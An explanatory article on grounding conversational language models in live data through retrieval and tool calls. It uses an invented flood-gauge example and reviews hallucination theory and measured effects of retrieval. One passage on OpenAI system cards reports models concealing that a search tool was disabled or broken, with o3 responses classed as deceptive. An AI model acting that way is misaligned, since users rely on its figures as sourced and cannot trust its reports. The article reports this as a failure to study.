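# Grounding a conversational language model in live data, and the limits of its reliability

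## What a language model remembers and what it must look up

A conversational language model is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. It predicts which short piece of text is likely to follow everything written so far, adds that piece, and repeats. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that developers make such a model in two stages. During pretraining, the program adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts a very large body of existing text well. Fine-tuning then steers it, typically using human feedback, towards useful replies that follow instructions. Parametric knowledge is whatever the finished model can state from its parameters, without looking anything up.

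A model's knowledge stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. Its parameters then stay fixed until developers retrain it, which is expensive and therefore rare. This hardly matters for a fact like the capital of Peru, but it matters a great deal for live data, meaning data that keep changing after training. The question-writing guidelines in *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, require questions that no model can answer from its training data, such as those about stock prices, current weather, system status and recent logs.

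A model can still answer such questions if the data reach it as text. Its context is all the text available to it when it answers: the user's question, the earlier conversation, the operator's standing instructions and anything fetched from elsewhere. Retrieval means fetching data from outside the model when someone asks a question, and grounding means making the answer depend on retrieved data that a person can see and check. Live data usually reach the model through a tool call, a structured request that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt with a typical example. The model names a weather function and fills in "San Francisco, CA" and "fahrenheit", the service returns "70F", and the model uses that figure in its reply.

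"70F" is a bare value. Anyone using a measurement to make a decision needs a measurement record, which gives the value, unit, place, time of observation, source and a quality flag showing whether the instrument's operator trusts the reading.

### The footbridge

In an invented example, a town closes a footbridge when the river reaches 3.10 m on a nearby gauge. At 14:15 the gauge reads 2.84 m, and the river is rising by 0.12 m an hour. At 14:40 the duty officer asks an assistant whether the bridge can stay open. The assistant's standing instructions include the closing rule, so the model has the 3.10 m threshold, but it has the 2.84 m reading only if something fetches it.

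| | Answer from memory | Grounded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | "The river is at about 2.3 m, well below the 3.10 m limit. The bridge can stay open." | "The gauge read 2.84 m at 14:15 and the river was rising 0.12 m an hour. At that rate it reaches 3.10 m at about 16:25. The bridge can stay open for now; check the gauge again well before then." |
| Where the level comes from | Text about this river, or rivers like it, from before the cutoff | A record that the officer can open |

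Both replies are fluent, and at 14:40 they give the same advice. But the answer from memory would still be the same at 17:00, when at the present rate the water would be at 3.17 m and the bridge should have been closed for half an hour.

A grounded answer is faithful if it agrees with the retrieved data and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. It can be one without the other. Suppose weed has jammed the gauge, so the record shows 2.84 m at 14:15 when the river really stood at 3.05 m. An assistant that reports 2.84 m is faithful but wrong by 21 cm. Now suppose the gauge works and the assistant correctly adds that the rain upstream has stopped. The remark is accurate but unfaithful, because the record contains nothing about rain. Comparing the answer with the record would reveal the unsupported remark about rain but not the error caused by the jammed gauge.

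The 2.3 m figure is false and has no support in the data supplied. A statement presented as fact with either fault is usually called a hallucination.

### Why a model invents a reading

A model's parameters cannot contain a value that a gauge records after training. Without retrieval, the model can only guess the value or decline to give one. Models sometimes guess even though declining seems clearly better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the statistics of pretraining and the way developers score models afterwards.

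The statistical part starts from the fact that any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an even mixture of true statements and random errors, and prove that the model generates errors at least about twice as often as the classifier misjudges statements. The model seldom misspells words because spelling follows patterns that the classifier can learn. Birthdays follow no such patterns, so when nothing in the training text separates the true date from the 364 false ones, the classifier must fail often, and so must the model, even if every sentence it trained on was true.

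How often depends on facts that appear only once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen a single time, the next bird has roughly a one-in-five chance of being a species not yet on the list. A pretrained model is in a similar position with arbitrary facts. To match the text it learned from, it has to leave some probability for facts it has not met, and it has no means of telling which of those are true. For questions whose right answers are random and unrelated to one another, the bound is

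err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate, N is the number of training examples, and sr is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, and tends to be small after pretraining. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, say in a single obituary, then with a billion examples the two middle terms together subtract about one percentage point, and a well-calibrated model should have an error rate of roughly 19% or more.

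Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier form of the result, which did not cover questions or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns then tested the idea in controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that hallucination fell with the share of facts seen only once in training. Deliberately worsening calibration by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases.

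None of this work used river gauges, and its findings apply to them imperfectly. A reading from 03:45 one night in 2019 is a very good example of a fact that appears only once in the training text, if it appears there at all. But river levels are not random in the way birthdays are. They cluster around the usual level for the season, so an invented reading will often be close to the true one and therefore hard to notice. The error will be largest during a flood. No theorem is needed to explain why a model can't recall today's reading, since it was never in the training text.

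The theory does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed table of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to abstain, and their second explanation addresses why it so often doesn't.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

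| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it was wrong nearly three times as often as the other model. For someone making a decision about a bridge, the other model is the better choice because it gives fewer wrong answers.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of (p − t)/(1 − t), so answering is better than abstaining only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

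*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tests this on four leading models of late 2025. It adds a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the safeguard cut errors in all four models, but it also cut accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score. Without it, at penalties of three and nine points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, worse than a model that refuses every question. The experiment changed the instructions to finished models without retraining them, so it supports the claim about incentives more directly than the claim that new scoring would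 yield models that invent less. It also used settled facts rather than live measurements.

Retrieval does not remove the incentive. When a search comes back empty, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess.

### Stored facts that a model fails to produce

Google Research found that the best models do not fail mainly on facts they never absorbed, so once-seen facts do not fully explain their errors. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), which it published in August 2026, summarizes a study that Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) had set out in full that February. The title refers to two possible reasons for a wrong answer, that the fact is missing from the parameters (an empty shelf) or that it is there but out of reach (a lost key).

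The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, the researchers gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded if most of the model's responses on either task were correct. To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, they asked where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it passed all four questions.

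Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models worked through intermediate steps before answering, which the researchers call thinking, the failures fell to 11–12%. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because one success is enough to count a fact as encoded, while recall requires four. The definitions don't explain the difference between obscure and popular facts, since they apply equally to both.

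This contradicts Kalai's argument less than it appears to. Kalai's lower bound applies to pretrained models and to facts that occur once in the training text, while a fact on Wikipedia has probably appeared there many times because other sites copy Wikipedia. The Google study does improve the outlook for old facts. If the height of a famous flood is already in the model's parameters, better recall may retrieve it.

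Reasoning cannot recover a river's level at 14:15 today, because the reading was taken after the model was trained. It can only produce an estimate based on what similar rivers usually do. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the strongest models had encoded but could not directly recall, and at most a fifth of those they had not encoded. They warn that relying on answers to the unencoded facts, which may be educated guesses, could encourage hallucination. The study did not test live data, since it kept only facts "not subject to change" and measured what models could answer without outside tools.

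### From the question to a grounded answer

The standard name for supplying a language model with information its parameters lack is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), in which Lewis, Perez and colleagues connected a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, a search component picked the five or ten best-matching passages, and the model wrote its answer with those passages in its context. To show that the system could be updated without retraining, the researchers asked it to name the holders of 82 offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It got about 70% right with a copy of Wikipedia from the correct year, and 12% or less with a copy from the wrong year.

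Swapping the copy updated the answers, but each copy was a snapshot, and the main one dated from December 2018. Lewis and colleagues noted that one of their test sets included the question "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?", which their system could not be expected to answer correctly without the passages supplied with the test. They had chosen not to use those passages. Most research on retrieval since then has also concerned documents. Unlike a document's content, a gauge's reading may be out of date within minutes.

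To answer the footbridge question, the assistant must first recognise that it needs to look something up. The correct response then depends on the tools available. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of when models decline to answer, accepts a statement that the model has no real-time access as the proper response to a question whose answer changes with time. *TOUMAII* (2026), a collection of good and bad tool calls, marks much the same response as a failure in a case where a small model was asked for the weather in Tokyo and replied that it had no weather data, even though a weather tool was available. The officer's assistant has a gauge service, so it should call that service.

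The model must then send a query that names the right gauge in a form the service accepts. In another *TOUMAII* example, the service did not recognise "Lisbon", and the model sent "Lisbon" again instead of trying "Lisboa". If the query succeeds, the service returns a record: 2.84 m, the footbridge gauge, 14:15, rising 0.12 m an hour, quality flag good. The model must read 2.84 as the level in metres on this gauge at 14:15, not at 14:40. The data age is the time between the observation and the use of the answer, here 25 minutes.

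The model then makes derived claims, which are conclusions it draws from retrieved values. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) repeats a distinction from Kalai and Vempala's work between arbitrary facts, which one can only learn by observation, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. The 2.84 m reading is an arbitrary fact, but the model can calculate the rest from the values it has retrieved. At the time of the reading, the river was 0.26 m below the closing level. At 0.12 m an hour, it would reach that level 2 hours and 10 minutes later, at 16:25. If the rise has continued since the reading, the water is already at about 2.89 m and the officer has an hour and three quarters left. These conclusions hold only as long as the river keeps rising at the same rate.

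The answer should therefore give 2.84 m as a reading, with the gauge and the time, and 16:25 as a projection that assumes a steady rise. The officer can then check the reading against the record and discard the projection if the rain gets heavier.

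## How much retrieval improves accuracy

A builder deciding whether to add retrieval needs to know how often the model is right with and without it. Coverage also matters, meaning the share of questions for which the source holds the needed data and the system finds it. Researchers have measured all three, but almost entirely on documents and published statistics rather than live readings.

### Official statistics from memory

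*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models recall official statistics from memory alone. It used 100 questions about population and health, such as a country's fertility rate in a given year, and asked each one about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 49–50% on the UK and US questions and 20% on the Nigerian ones. The three strongest scored 66–79% on the UK and US questions, but no model scored above 31% on Nigeria in any of the five languages tested.

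The researchers then assembled 6,689 English questions covering all 54 African countries and gave them to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It answered 97.7% of the politics questions correctly and 95.8% of those on culture, but only 26.0% of the 5,358 on statistics. Anyone who tested it only on capitals and presidents would greatly overestimate how well it knew birth rates. A builder should therefore test a model's memory on the kind of question that users will ask.

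The 26% is a strict score, because the grader counted near misses the same as wild guesses and refusals, allowing only for rounding. Claude Opus 5 was also the grader. That matters less here than it would for essays, because the grader had a reference figure to compare each answer with, and a program had fetched the statistical figures directly from international databases.

Afolabi and colleagues think the models do poorly because statistical offices publish these figures in tables inside PDF reports, while most training text is ordinary prose. They reject the idea that the models' knowledge is simply out of date, because scores were about as low on the 2006 census (9.2%) as on a 2024 survey (8.6%). That comparison is weak, since only three of the questions drew on the 2006 census. They also cite LocalBench, an earlier test about American counties, in which accuracy was 56.8% on narrative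 questions and below 15.5% on numerical ones, so part of the problem is with numbers in general.

They predict that retrieval from official tables would help, but they did not test this. The problem is worse for river levels, because agencies publish them as long columns of figures that people rarely discuss in prose. A model answering from memory would probably score below 26% on questions like last March's level at the footbridge.

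### DataGemma and the tables of Data Commons

Google had tried retrieval from official tables two years earlier. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company connected language models to Data Commons, its open collection of more than 250 billion public data points from bodies such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. Google released two variants of the resulting models under the name DataGemma. One retrieves whole tables before answering, and the other looks up individual figures as it writes.

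A user of the table variant might ask whether US states with a lot of coal-fired power also have high rates of lung disease. A small model fine-tuned for this task breaks the question into simpler ones of the form "What is this measure in this place?" Data Commons software matches each of these to a variable and a place and returns a table. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then answers the original question with all the tables in its context.

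The researchers wrote 101 test queries and compared this arrangement with Gemini 1.5 Pro on its own. They tried two sizes of question-writing model, 9 billion and 27 billion parameters.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | With tables (9B question writer) | With tables (27B question writer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered with statistics | 9% | 24% | 29% |
| Statistical claims made | 28 | 210 | 190 |
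| Claims judged accurate | 39% | 98.6% | 98.9% |

The rise from 39% to 99% is less decisive than it looks because the 99% measures only faithfulness, or agreement with the retrieved table. A claim could still have passed if the system had fetched the wrong table and Gemini had copied it perfectly. Similarly, the footbridge assistant could score just as well by accurately quoting a reading from a gauge ten miles upstream.

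The 39% cannot measure the same thing, because the unaided model had no table to match. It also comes from only 28 claims, 11 of them correct, in about nine answers. The other nine-tenths of the unaided model's answers contained no statistics. So for most of the queries that gained a figure, retrieval improved a vague answer rather than correcting a wrong one.

The low coverage is at least as important as the high accuracy. More than 70 of the 101 queries got no statistic from Data Commons. Five of those were requests that needed no statistics, such as one for a haiku, which the researchers included to check that fine-tuning had not damaged the model's other abilities. When the larger model wrote the questions, the most common cause of failure was a lack of relevant data in Data Commons (43% of cases). In another 31%, the model wrote incomplete or incorrect questions, and in 8%, Gemini received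 the tables but did not use them. Better training or a newer model can fix badly written questions, but neither can supply data that the source lacks.

The interleaved variant had weaker results, but they are probably more useful to a builder. In this variant, a fine-tuned model writes an answer with its own figures and adds a short question beside each one describing what the figure is meant to be. The software sends each question to Data Commons and shows any value it returns next to the model's own for comparison. Data Commons returned a value for only about a quarter of the questions.

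| | 7B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Values returned by Data Commons | 366 | 114 |
| Data Commons value right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

Most of the wrong values that Data Commons returned were for a slightly different statistic than the one requested, often because the service did not have the exact series.

The 58% and 99% figures differ largely because evaluators checked different things. In the table variant, they compared the answer with whatever table the system had retrieved. In the interleaved variant, they compared the returned value with what the user had asked, so fetching the wrong statistic counted as an error. The duty officer at the footbridge needs a reading from the right gauge, quoted exactly, so the 58% is closer to the accuracy that matters there. Even in the table variant, only 72–76% of the conclusions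 that Gemini drew from the figures were accurate, and such errors can occur even when retrieval has worked.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they did most of the evaluation themselves, although people who were not authors checked the interleaved figures. The models' own scores of 5% and 17% may also make retrieval look better than it was. Fine-tuning seems to have led the models to produce more statistics, and the researchers suspect that the smaller model became more prone to hallucination.

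In the study, people with no knowledge of the project also preferred the interleaved answers to the ordinary model's, in 62% of comparisons for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. The researchers noticed that these people tended to favour answers containing statistics. Since about two in five of the retrieved statistics were wrong, a user's approval is poor evidence that retrieval has made an assistant more accurate.

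### The same prompts with browsing off and on

A cleaner test gives one model the same prompts with retrieval off and then on. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes such a test for web browsing. The prompts asked for detailed answers about broad concepts, detailed answers about specific objects such as people or places, or biographies of notable people. Another OpenAI model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them in batches of ten, using its own browsing tool. Each cell shows the percentage of claims that were wrong, first without browsing and then with it.

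| Model | Broad concepts | Specific objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

Browsing improved accuracy most on biographies, where it cut o4-mini's error rate from more than a third of claims to about one in twenty. It helped little on broad concepts, and o4-mini did slightly worse on them when browsing. This is probably because biographies consist largely of arbitrary facts, such as dates and appointments, while many pages explain the same broad concept in different ways, so a model has had more chances to learn it.

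On all three sets of prompts, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without web access than o3 made with it. For well-documented subjects, a builder may therefore gain more by changing the model than by adding a search tool, but this does not apply to live readings.

The method has weaknesses. The model that checked the claims was also one of the models under test. It checked them on the web, so an answer that repeated a web page's mistake could pass if the checker relied on the same page. In a separate test on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that an automated grader and human checkers agreed on 75% of claims. Staff who examined the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. Given that much disagreement, the drop from 1.1% to 0.7% means little, but the drop from 37.7% to 5.1% is too large to dismiss.

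OpenAI's factuality results from 2026 compare newer models with older ones, so they do not show how much retrieval contributed. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts: conversations that depended heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further substantial reduction from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged.

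Those results suggest that retrieval may improve accuracy on general knowledge less now than it did for o3, because newer models make fewer errors to begin with. The results are not conclusive, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

The Astra card also covers a failure that retrieval makes possible. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a similar 2025 test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses and 11% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive. An assistant with a broken connection to its source may therefore be worse than one that never had a source, because users expect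 its figures to come from that source.

### Medical questions inside and outside the source

Two medical studies compared answers with and without retrieval from a trusted reference work. Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026), in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, used LiverTox, a US government reference on medicines that can damage the liver. They split its entries for 1,343 drugs into 8,759 passages. When a question named a drug, the system searched only that drug's entry and gave the model the five best-matching passages.

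Three liver specialists then rated answers to 25 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 4.58 for accuracy with retrieval and 3.64 without it. The specialists found no hallucinations in any answer that used retrieved passages, including those from Mistral-7B, a far smaller model. GPT-4o produced several hallucinations without retrieval. For example, it rated the epilepsy drug phenytoin D for likelihood of causing liver injury, while LiverTox rates it A, the highest score.

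When GPT-4o was told to refer only to LiverTox but wasn't given the text, its accuracy score was 3.24, not significantly different from its score without the instruction. It began some answers with "According to the LiverTox database" and then gave the wrong score. A builder who tells a model to use official gauge readings without supplying them can similarly expect it to invent a level and attribute it to the right agency.

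The test favoured retrieval. The researchers chose well-documented drugs and used generic names that matched the LiverTox entries, and the system found relevant passages for all 25 questions. The specialists judged answers against LiverTox and counted any statement missing from it as a hallucination, so a true statement from another source would have counted against the model answering from memory. Rao and colleagues show how well retrieval can work when coverage is complete. Their result is a useful upper limit, but it doesn't predict how well retrieval would work with a source that has gaps.

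*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, by Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, shows how chatbots respond when their source has gaps. The researchers built six chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Two used the cancer information website of Japan's National Cancer Center, two used Google search results, and two had no source. The researchers asked each chatbot 62 questions in Japanese. The website covered half of the questions, and the rest were on topics that people had raised on a public question forum but the website did not cover. Every prompt told the chatbot to say so if it did not know the answer.

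| Source | Model | Covered by the website: answers, and how many had hallucinations | Not covered: answers, and how many had hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Center website | GPT-4 | 22, of which 0 | 0 |
| Cancer Center website | GPT-3.5 | 30, of which 2 | 0 |
| Google results | GPT-4 | 14, of which 2 | 16, of which 6 |
| Google results | GPT-3.5 | 28, of which 3 | 22, of which 11 |
| None | GPT-4 | 31, of which 12 | 31, of which 11 |
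| None | GPT-3.5 | 31, of which 15 | 31, of which 10 |

Retrieval from the website removed nearly all the hallucinations on questions the website covered, and led both models to decline every question it didn't cover. But GPT-4 also declined nine questions that the website answered, so a patient who needed one of those answers would not have received it.

Nishisako and colleagues give hallucination rates of 19% and 35% on uncovered questions for the chatbots that searched Google, but those percentages include questions the chatbots declined. Among the answers they gave, 6 of 16 (38%) and 11 of 22 (50%) contained hallucinations, compared with 35% and 32% for the chatbots with no source. Searching the web made the chatbots answer these questions less often, but there is no sign that it made their answers more reliable.

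When asked which mushroom worked best against cancer, both Google chatbots named turkey tail, as did the GPT-4 chatbot with no source. The reviewers found no evidence to support that answer. The researchers suspect that the search results contained misinformation, but they did not check the pages. The numbers are small, the models are old, and a single reviewer classified most of the answers. The study also defined hallucination broadly, including unsupported claims that could cause medical harm. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a model repeats whatever its source contains.

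Newer models also rarely decline to answer when they have no sources to consult. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but unsupported*, asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to judge the liver risk of 47 drugs. For each drug, every model answered three times from memory and three times from a packet of research abstracts. For 38 of the drugs, the packet contained no direct evidence. The models abstained on only 5–33% of those drugs when answering from memory, but on all of them when given the packet, as the instructions required. This shows that current models reliably follow an instruction to abstain when evidence is missing, but not that they would notice the absence without being told to look for it.

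The packet also had gaps. A later search found direct evidence for five more drugs, so the packet had originally covered 9 of the 14 with such evidence, or 64%. For the other five, the models correctly followed the rule and abstained, which left the user without evidence that existed. Coverage depends on the search as much as on the source, and a user who sees only an abstention cannot tell whether the search missed the evidence or the source lacked it.

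### What the FACTS scores can and cannot show

The FACTS tests seem to offer a comparison of memory and retrieval on many models at once. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 leading models on four kinds of task. One of them, Parametric, asks short questions that a model must answer from memory, and another, Search, gives the model a web search tool. These are some of the accuracy scores from December 2025:

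| Model | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The difference between the two columns does not measure how much retrieval improves accuracy, because the two tests use different questions. VentureBeat's *the 70 factuality ceiling* cites the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's two scores as support for not relying on a model's memory for critical facts. The advice is sound, but the scores do not support it.

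In Google DeepMind's announcement of the tests, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), a typical Parametric question asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The answer is a single fact from Wikipedia. A Search question from the same announcement asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers identified only by their Olympic careers, so a model must work out who they are, look up three dates and add them.

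The researchers also selected the questions in each set to be difficult. They kept a Parametric question only if five freely downloadable models had all failed to answer it from memory. For Search, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and from some groups of questions they also removed those that a Gemini model could answer with search. The difference between the columns therefore reflects both the effect of searching and the way the questions were selected, so neither Gemini 2.5 Pro's nearly equal scores nor Claude 4.5 Opus's 43-point gap shows how much search helped.

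Cheng and colleagues give one comparison of accuracy on the same questions with and without search. While building the Search set, they tried questions that replace a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon. Gemini models of the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it. This is a much smaller gain than in the liver study, where the model received the right passages for every question. Here a model had to identify the person before it could look up the fact, and searching does not help much if the model fails at that step.

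The Search scores are still a useful measure of a model's reliability with a search tool. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on the questions it attempted, but it got about one in ten of those wrong and declined 22% of the questions. The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that by March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both tests, with 85.56% on Search and 78.93% on Parametric. Subtracting one of these newer scores from the other would be no more informative than subtracting the earlier ones.

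### Coverage and live readings

The gains from retrieval were largest where the source covered the question and the model had little reliable knowledge of its own. For a particular assistant, a builder can estimate the overall result from three quantities. Let c be the coverage, a the accuracy on covered questions, and m the accuracy of the model's memory on the rest. If the assistant falls back on memory when it finds nothing, the share of right answers is

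ca + (1 − c)m

If the model declines to answer instead, the share of right answers is only ca, but the share of wrong answers falls from c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − m) to c(1 − a).

Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions about official statistics. It answers 26% correctly from memory, as in NaijaFacts, and uses retrieval to answer 90% of the questions that retrieval covers correctly. The 90% figure is invented but plausible.

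| Questions covered | Falls back on memory | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 right, 55 wrong | 27 right, 3 wrong, 70 unanswered |
| 80 | 77 right, 23 wrong | 72 right, 8 wrong, 20 unanswered |

At the table's lower coverage, which is close to DataGemma's, falling back on memory produces 18 more right answers and 52 more wrong ones. For decisions such as closing a bridge, the extra right answers don't justify the extra wrong ones. Builders would probably gain more from extending coverage than from raising accuracy. With 30 questions covered, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% adds fewer than three right answers, while extending coverage to 80 questions adds 45, even if the assistant declines the rest. Builders can check coverage before writing any software by searching the source by hand for answers to questions users have already asked.

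For live readings, m is close to zero unless a rough guess counts as right, so the case for adding retrieval does not depend on any of these studies. The town needs to know how often the officer's assistant will fetch the right reading from the right gauge and report it correctly, including on nights when the gauge service is down.

None of the comparisons with retrieval on and off measured how much live data improves accuracy. Data Commons holds published statistics, and the medical sources were reference works and research abstracts. FACTS reviewers removed any Search question whose answer seemed likely to change within five years. OpenAI's tests on real conversations may include some questions about current prices or weather, but OpenAI gives no separate result for them.

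Part of the reason may be that answers from live data are harder to check later. A reviewer can look up a fertility rate or a drug's liver score weeks later and find the same value. But if someone checks the officer's 14:40 answer at 17:00, the gauge may read 3.17 m, and they will need the archived 14:15 record to tell whether 2.84 m was right.

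## Finding the right measurement, or establishing that there is none

The officer's question, "Can the bridge stay open?", contains nothing a gauge service could look up. The assistant must first decide that the question needs data, then settle four details the officer did not mention. The quantity is the water level, although the same station may also report flow. The place is one particular gauge. The period is the latest reading, plus enough earlier ones to show how fast the river is rising. The unit is metres above the gauge's zero mark, as in the town's 3.10 m rule, rather than metres above sea level, which an agency may also publish.

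*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates ambiguous requests, which have more than one meaning, from underspecified ones, which are clear but omit something the answer depends on. It argues that ambiguity is easier to detect because the competing meanings are present in the wording, while a model can silently assume a missing value. But a gauge name can be ambiguous without the wording showing it. If an agency has two gauges called Mill Lane, the assistant can find out only from the list of stations.

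### Four designs for the lookup

A builder can choose how much of this work to leave to the model. No published test seems to have compared the four main designs on the same questions, so these ratings are inferred from how each design works.

| Design | Control | Range | Cost | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lookup on every question | Highest, since a programmer chooses the gauge and fields once | Only questions the programmer foresaw | One cheap call each time, needed or not | The same query every time |
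| Tool call the model chooses | The model picks the moment and the gauge | Whatever the tools offer | Low, but the model may skip a call it needs | A log of calls and their arguments |
| Database query the model writes | The model also picks the filters and calculations | Anything the database can answer | Extra model calls to write and repair queries | The exact query, for someone who can read it |
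| Open web search | Lowest, since the model also picks the source | Anything on the public web | Highest, with many pages and files to read | A web page, which may later change |

In *SAGE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a sleep-care assistant that combines two of these designs. A mattress sensor and a watch send readings to a database. Once a day, a scheduler runs fixed queries and messages the user only if something has changed markedly, for example by more than 30% from the seven-day average. The fixed queries avoid the cost and instability of writing new ones each day.

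SAGE first sorts each user question into one of three groups. It treats a question about why regular sleep matters as chat, and the model answers from memory. It treats "How much deep sleep did I get last night?" as a data question, so the model writes a database query and reports the result, 1 hour and 15 minutes. SAGE does not track coffee, so it treats a question about coffee as unsupported, and the assistant replies that it cannot answer. If a data question concerns a period without readings, the assistant replies that no records exist.

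The evaluation was small, with 90 test questions written by a language model, 30 each for simple lookups, comparisons and periods without data. The researchers checked whether each query ran and matched the question, whether the numbers were right, and whether the reply described them faithfully. Simple lookups and most comparisons passed every check. Some queries comparing two periods failed to run, some about "this week" extended into the future, and some counted the same measurement twice because two devices had recorded it.

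Lee and colleagues give no separate score for the periods without data, so it is unknown how reliably SAGE reports missing records. They also left out unsupported questions because they expected SAGE to handle them consistently. The test therefore could not show how often SAGE would send the coffee question to the database.

### Whether the model makes the call

A model that chooses when to look something up may fail to do so. The study closest to live data comes from robotics. In *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human–Robot Conversation*, Lee, Gillet and colleagues (2026) filmed a person talking to a robot in six home scenes. In one, the person asked whether a plant looked healthy. The language model could call functions to look at the person, look at an object, search the room or request a camera image. Two annotators marked what the robot should have done at each turn.

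| | OpenAI Realtime | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made that annotators thought necessary (precision) | 88% | 84% |
| Necessary calls that the model made (recall) | 62% | 60% |
| Recall for camera images only | 60% | 62% |

The models requested a camera image only when they needed one, but they failed to request one in about 40% of the turns that needed it. The overall recall overstates the models' performance because it includes looking at the person, which the robot did by default. Without that function, average recall falls to about 50% for OpenAI's model and 46% for Google's.

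The figures are rough because each version of the system appeared in only six videos and the annotators agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They differed mainly over which of two object functions the robot should use. Still, both models erred by looking too rarely.

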